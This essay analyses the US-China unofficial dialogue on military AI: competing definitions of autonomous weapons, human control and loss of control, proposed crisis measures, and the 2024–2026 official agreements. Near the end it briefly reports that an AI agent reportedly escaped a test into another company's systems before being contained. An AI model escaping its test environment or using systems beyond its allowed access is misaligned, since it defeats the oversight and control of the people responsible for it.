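| Autonomous weapons system | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it | No single definition. "Unacceptable" systems are lethal, operate without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that people cannot predict. "Acceptable" ones stay under human control and allow people to intervene at any time |
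| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to ensure that an attack is lawful. They have proper training, and the weapon's design and testing ensure effective control | People confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | The system fails to operate in line with the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

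A drone that circles over an area, looks for enemy radars and attacks them without asking permission is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, even if its operator can call it off. The drone is not "unacceptable" under the Chinese definition, because that category appears to require all five features and the operator can stop this drone. If the two governments agreed to keep autonomous weapons out of a stretch of sea, and China understood the ban to cover only unacceptable systems, China could send in the drone believing it was complying, while the Americans would see a clear violation.

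The Chinese categories also leave a gap. An underwater drone that loses contact with its operator after launch is not "acceptable", since nobody can intervene. But if it attacks only one type of warship and does not learn during its mission, it is not "unacceptable" either. CISS does not explain what rules would apply to it.

A ban on the unacceptable category would constrain an army very little, since few commanders would want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped. The American definition is broader but does not ban anything. It comes from a Defense Department directive that requires commanders and operators to be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires a senior review of some autonomous weapons, as Qi Haotian notes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues.

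The definitions of meaningful human control differ in a more useful way. An operator might study a target, check that attacking it is lawful, and launch a well-tested weapon that finds and hits the target an hour later. This could meet the American definition but would not meet the Chinese one if nobody confirmed the strike before it happened. The reverse could be true if a tired operator approved 40 strikes in a row without time to examine them.

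In the joint Brookings paper, Sun warns that in the second case, the person supposedly in control often has little real chance to intervene. A good agreement would combine the two definitions, requiring both an informed decision and confirmation close to the time of the strike. Its drafters would still need to persuade both militaries to accept the term, which CISS describes as a scholarly concept with no official military standing.

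The difference between the two definitions of "loss of control" would matter if the two governments promised to report such incidents to each other. Suppose a drone mistakes a truck for a tank and its operator immediately shuts it down. The Chinese definition appears to cover this, because the system did not do what people intended. The American definition does not, because the operator was still in charge. China might then report malfunctions that the Americans considered minor, and suspect the Americans of hiding their own.

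The Chinese experts also include cases in which terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans would usually call that misuse, since the AI may be doing what its user wants.

Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, suggests borrowing two tests from international law that courts have used to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group it supports. The stricter test, "effective control", requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. This is a poor model for weapons, because a government whose drone killed people by mistake could deny responsibility by saying that nobody had told the drone to fire.

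The most informative Chinese entries tend to be the least official. The CISS entry on autonomous weapons reproduces part of a paper stating China's position, which China submitted to the United Nations in 2022 and foreign experts could already read. They had less information about Chinese views on "meaningful human control" or "loss of control", which the Chinese team had to define itself. Those entries show how well-connected Chinese experts think, but the People's Liberation Army has not adopted them.

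The teams produced parallel glossaries, in which each side defines the terms separately so that readers can compare them. Most of the terms appear in both. Brookings had explained in April 2024 that the teams were comparing their governments' published definitions and were not looking for a common one. CISS reported a "joint interpretation" of 25 terms, which most likely means that both sides had explained how they understood them. Calling the result a shared glossary is therefore misleading, although Andrew Forrest called it a "common glossary" at the Brookings webinar and Xiao spoke of a "joint glossary" when describing what the nuclear example had inspired.

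Parallel definitions were easier to produce because neither team had to persuade the other to change its wording. They are also more honest than a vague compromise that each government could interpret as it liked. But the two countries would still have to reconcile the definitions before signing any agreement that depends on them. In the later joint Brookings paper, Colin Kahl wrote that the two countries had yet to develop "mutual definitions" of dangerous military actions involving AI.

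## What the experts agreed and whether it reached governments

A glossary shows what each side means by its terms but doesn't commit either side to a rule. The two teams have also affirmed some principles, and John Allen listed three of them in December 2020, in the essays by Fu and Allen. First, AI-enabled weapons systems should comply with international law, and countries should train the people who build and operate them and hold those people responsible. Second, the systems should work under "appropriate human oversight or control", given their technical limits. Third, the two sides should keep talking about the risks.

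Both governments had already accepted much of this. In November 2019, a month after the first round, the United States, China and the other parties to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons endorsed a set of guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The experts' wording on oversight was also loose. The American government usually describes the human judgment it requires as "appropriate", while many other governments and campaigners prefer to talk about "control".

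Fu Ying's essay goes further than Allen's by saying that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". No existing AI system clearly meets that standard, so the prohibition, taken literally, would cover every AI tool that advises a commander. Allen's list includes no such prohibition, and the American team may never have agreed to one.

The best-known agreement came later. In its April 2024 commentary, Brookings wrote that the teams had built a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This is clearer than the 2020 principles, but it covers only the last step. If an AI system wrongly told a president that missiles would land in ten minutes and the president ordered a strike, a human would still have made the final decision, but based on the system's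 mistake. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. Sun would instead examine each step from deployment to decision for its specific dangers.

None of these principles, including the nuclear one, binds either government. Allen wrote that they reflected the views of the experts and "not necessarily their respective governments".

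### A joint paper on military AI crises

Members of both teams have since published more detailed ideas in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. CISS posted Xiao Qian's contribution to the Brookings paper on 18 November 2025, two days after the Dubai round, so the paper dates from about then. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote the main part, and Colin Kahl, Sun and Xiao replied under their own names rather than taking a joint position.

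Sisson divides a military AI crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis starts when an AI system fails or when a government uses one dangerously, knowingly or not. Other states see the system's action, the action causes harm, and the injured state responds.

For example, a solar storm might garble the signals that guide a military drone. The drone strays over a border and crashes into a fuel depot, killing several workers. The country that owns the depot responds by jamming every drone in the area. This could start a second crisis, because deliberate disruption is also on Sisson's list of things that can start one, and the jammed drones may fail in ways that nobody has tested.

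Two governments can't deal with every possible crisis at once, so Sisson asks how they could decide what to tackle first. The usual method is to multiply the probability of an event by its seriousness. But there is no accepted way to estimate the probability, which can make the ranking meaningless. Suppose a false nuclear warning could kill ten million people. If the chance each year is one in a thousand, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, but if it is one in ten million, the expected toll is one. A kind of drone accident that reliably kills ten people a year would rank far below the false warning on the higher estimate and above it on the lower one.

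Governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis, but anyone can turn one scenario into ten by describing it more finely. Or they could start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun likes this option best because it is practical, but warns that an "immature" technology might suddenly come into use, so governments would have to keep watching the other systems too. Sisson admits there is no reason to trust one method more than another, but says policymakers shouldn't use the uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing.

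Kahl moved on to what the two governments might actually do. Most of his suggestions are confidence-building measures, steps that lower the chance of one state misreading another. In the Brookings paper he proposed that they explore:

- a shared way of classifying AI failures and incidents, and shared definitions of dangerous military actions involving AI
- an exchange of their principles for testing military AI, without handing over any code
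- advance notice of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, followed by a report on the safety lessons
- standard procedures for contacting each other when a military AI system does something unintended
- a promise not to fake official messages with AI, and agreed ways to verify a voice or text
- a pledge that a person will authorize any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one side's jets intercept the other's aircraft
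- a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications

Kahl chose modest measures because limits on military AI would be hard to check. Civilian and military networks may run the same software, and an observer can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Inspections thorough enough to find out could expose military secrets.

The same difficulty weakens some of his own proposals. Chinese satellites might spot an unannounced American drone exercise, but they couldn't show whether AI was flying the drones. The nuclear pledge would be even harder to check, because the victim of an intrusion may never learn what tools the intruder used. It also wouldn't cover ordinary hacking. The procedures for contacting each other and verifying messages look more promising, since the two sides could test them together without inspecting each other's weapons.

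Sun's reply focuses on what human control should mean for different systems. In nuclear command and lethal targeting, Sun argues, a person should either approve each action or supervise the system and be able to step in. Some surveillance and supply systems could eventually run without approval or supervision. That seems too relaxed about surveillance, because leaders rely on it to learn whether an attack has begun.

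Sun and Xiao both call for "red lines" but use the term differently. Sun means military uses of AI that every major power would rule out, while Xiao means sensitive areas in which the two countries can't cooperate. Xiao wants both governments to stop enlarging those areas.

Xiao and Kahl also differ on how much trust has to come first. Xiao described American export controls and investment restrictions as part of a security dilemma, and called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Kahl's measures are for governments that do not trust each other. By September 2026 Xiao had moved closer to Kahl's position, arguing that practical cooperation could exist alongside competition and suggesting that the governments begin by naming emergency contacts for AI incidents. Xiao still thought that official talks needed "a minimum level of mutual confidence" to make much progress.

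### Did any of this reach the two governments?

Members of the dialogue have several times proposed something that the two governments later did, at least in part.

| Official step | What members had already said |
|---|---|
| November 2023: Biden and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI | Fu Ying called for official talks in December 2020 |
| May 2024: the governments meet in Geneva | Brookings suggested topics in April 2024 |
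| November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Brookings published the teams' nuclear principle in April 2024 |
| May 2026: Trump and Xi agree to start government talks on AI | Xiao called for open official channels in November 2025 |
| September 2026: the governments agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | Kahl proposed procedures for communicating about military AI incidents in November 2025 |
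| November 2026: Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military AI decisions, according to the American treasury secretary | Kahl proposed a pledge on human authorization of weapons in November 2025 |

The order of events doesn't show that the dialogue caused any of these steps, because many other people, including officials, were proposing the same things.

The dialogue's supporters cite the Lima statement as their example. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes it as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed the principle. At the Brookings webinar two months after Lima, Kahl said the members were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed something the teams had agreed on, but he did not say the teams had caused it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, came closer to claiming that when he told the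 audience that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is hard to believe, because the glossaries had come out only three months before Lima and the presidents didn't need one to say that humans should decide whether to start a nuclear war.

The principle was already American policy when the teams published it. The Biden administration's *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made a similar commitment with the United States that summer. The American promise is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers the information that reaches the president.

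Kahl was the under secretary of defense for policy in 2022, and his office was responsible for the review. He joined the dialogue after leaving that job, so the idea may have come to the dialogue at least partly from the American government. But the teams had discussed a nuclear scenario as early as October 2021, and their private agreement could be older than the commentary that made it public.

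Washington was pressing Beijing through its own channels. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western commitment. The dialogue could still have helped persuade Beijing to agree. Chinese members with ties to the military or the foreign ministry might have told officials that the Americans were serious and that the principle was not a trap. But China may have agreed simply because the promise required little of it. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and the statement included no inspections.

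Another unofficial US–China series on AI met in Thailand in May 2024, six months before Lima, and could claim credit on the same grounds.

Several members briefed officials from the United States and other countries in New York in September 2025. That was ten months after Lima, so the briefing can't explain the statement, though it could have affected what came later. Members may also have carried ideas into government by taking jobs there, but this is hard to trace because Brookings has not published a full list of the American team. The most convincing evidence of influence would be an official's account of a memo or a game that changed a negotiating position. Kahl and Forrest offered none at the webinar.

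The Geneva meeting suggests that the dialogue did not have much influence. Weeks beforehand, Brookings had suggested that the governments discuss accidental escalation, cyberattacks on hospitals and dams, dangerous pathogens, and deepfakes. The meeting produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs. Diplomats responsible for North America led the Chinese side, while the White House and the State Department sent senior officials specializing in AI safety and technology. Ryan Hass blamed the poor result on mismatched expectations about the agenda. If both governments had been listening to the experts in the dialogue, who had been talking to each other for more than four years, those experts should have been well placed to prevent the mismatch.

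### The official talks since May 2026

The Trump administration was slow to take up the subject. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Trump sounded less sure in a Fox News interview quoted by Geopolitechs, saying that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard for competitors to agree on them.

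The first session took place in September as part of US–China trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, but the two governments did announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

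Before Trump's November trip to Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks there would cover testing methods and a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government seems to have published an account of those talks.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The agreement's scope is unclear from his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke only of "major" military operations. Kahl's proposed pledge covers routine encounters at sea and in the air, where an accident seems most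 likely, but an agreement limited to major operations would not apply to a patrol boat that fired on a coast guard ship by mistake. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The governments' choice of words is another sign that the experts' influence is limited. The teams wrote their glossaries to prevent confusion about what terms mean. But in September the White House said the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported. Most specialists use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. If Bessent's rule applies only to that kind of AI, it doesn't cover ordinary military drones.

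### Objections to the dialogue

Hass said on the Brookings podcast that he had heard doubts about Track II talks both inside and outside government. The obvious one is that the participants can't decide anything. R. David Edelman conceded that they will never have more access than officials, but argued that they can contribute better ideas. Xiao describes a related "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety researchers have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the power to act on it.

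This is a good reason for officials to listen to outsiders, but they may not. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, said at an event there in October 2026 that official talks matter because they give the Chinese side a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If Chan is right, an idea from the dialogue may make no progress in China until the leadership has approved the subject.

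Another complaint is that the exchange is uneven, because the United States has published more of its military AI policy than China has. When Jacquelyn Schneider pointed this out at the webinar, none of the Chinese panelists responded before Hass moved on to another question. One answer is that the Americans have more to gain from conversation because China publishes less for them to read. However, they hear the opinions of Chinese scholars, which may differ from the Chinese military's plans.

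Members say that politics limits what they can achieve. Xiao told the webinar that the teams had met their original objectives, but that tension between the countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". In September 2026 he advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before official talks. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents still reached the agreement that Bessent described, which suggests that such restraint isn't essential for a broad declaration. Detailed measures may need more goodwill, because officials from both countries would have to keep working on them after the summit.

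James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that AI is ready for arms control. At the October event he said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. His objection applies less to what Kahl proposes than to a treaty, because most of Kahl's proposals don't limit what either side can build.

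The dialogue has also moved toward subjects where the two governments' interests overlap more. In 2020 Allen mentioned non-state actors, but mainly as groups that might exploit AI weapons. In 2026 Edelman spoke of terrorists using AI to develop biological weapons, and the teams now also discuss loss of control. Xiao gives an example of how loss of control can cross borders. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it.

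The two governments should find it easier to agree on keeping terrorists from making a pathogen than on drones, because neither army would have to give up a weapon. Agreeing on cyberattacks is harder because both countries conduct cyber operations. Xiao has suggested that the two governments identify infrastructure that should be off-limits and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled attacks. These lists would restrict the countries' own hackers as well as criminals.
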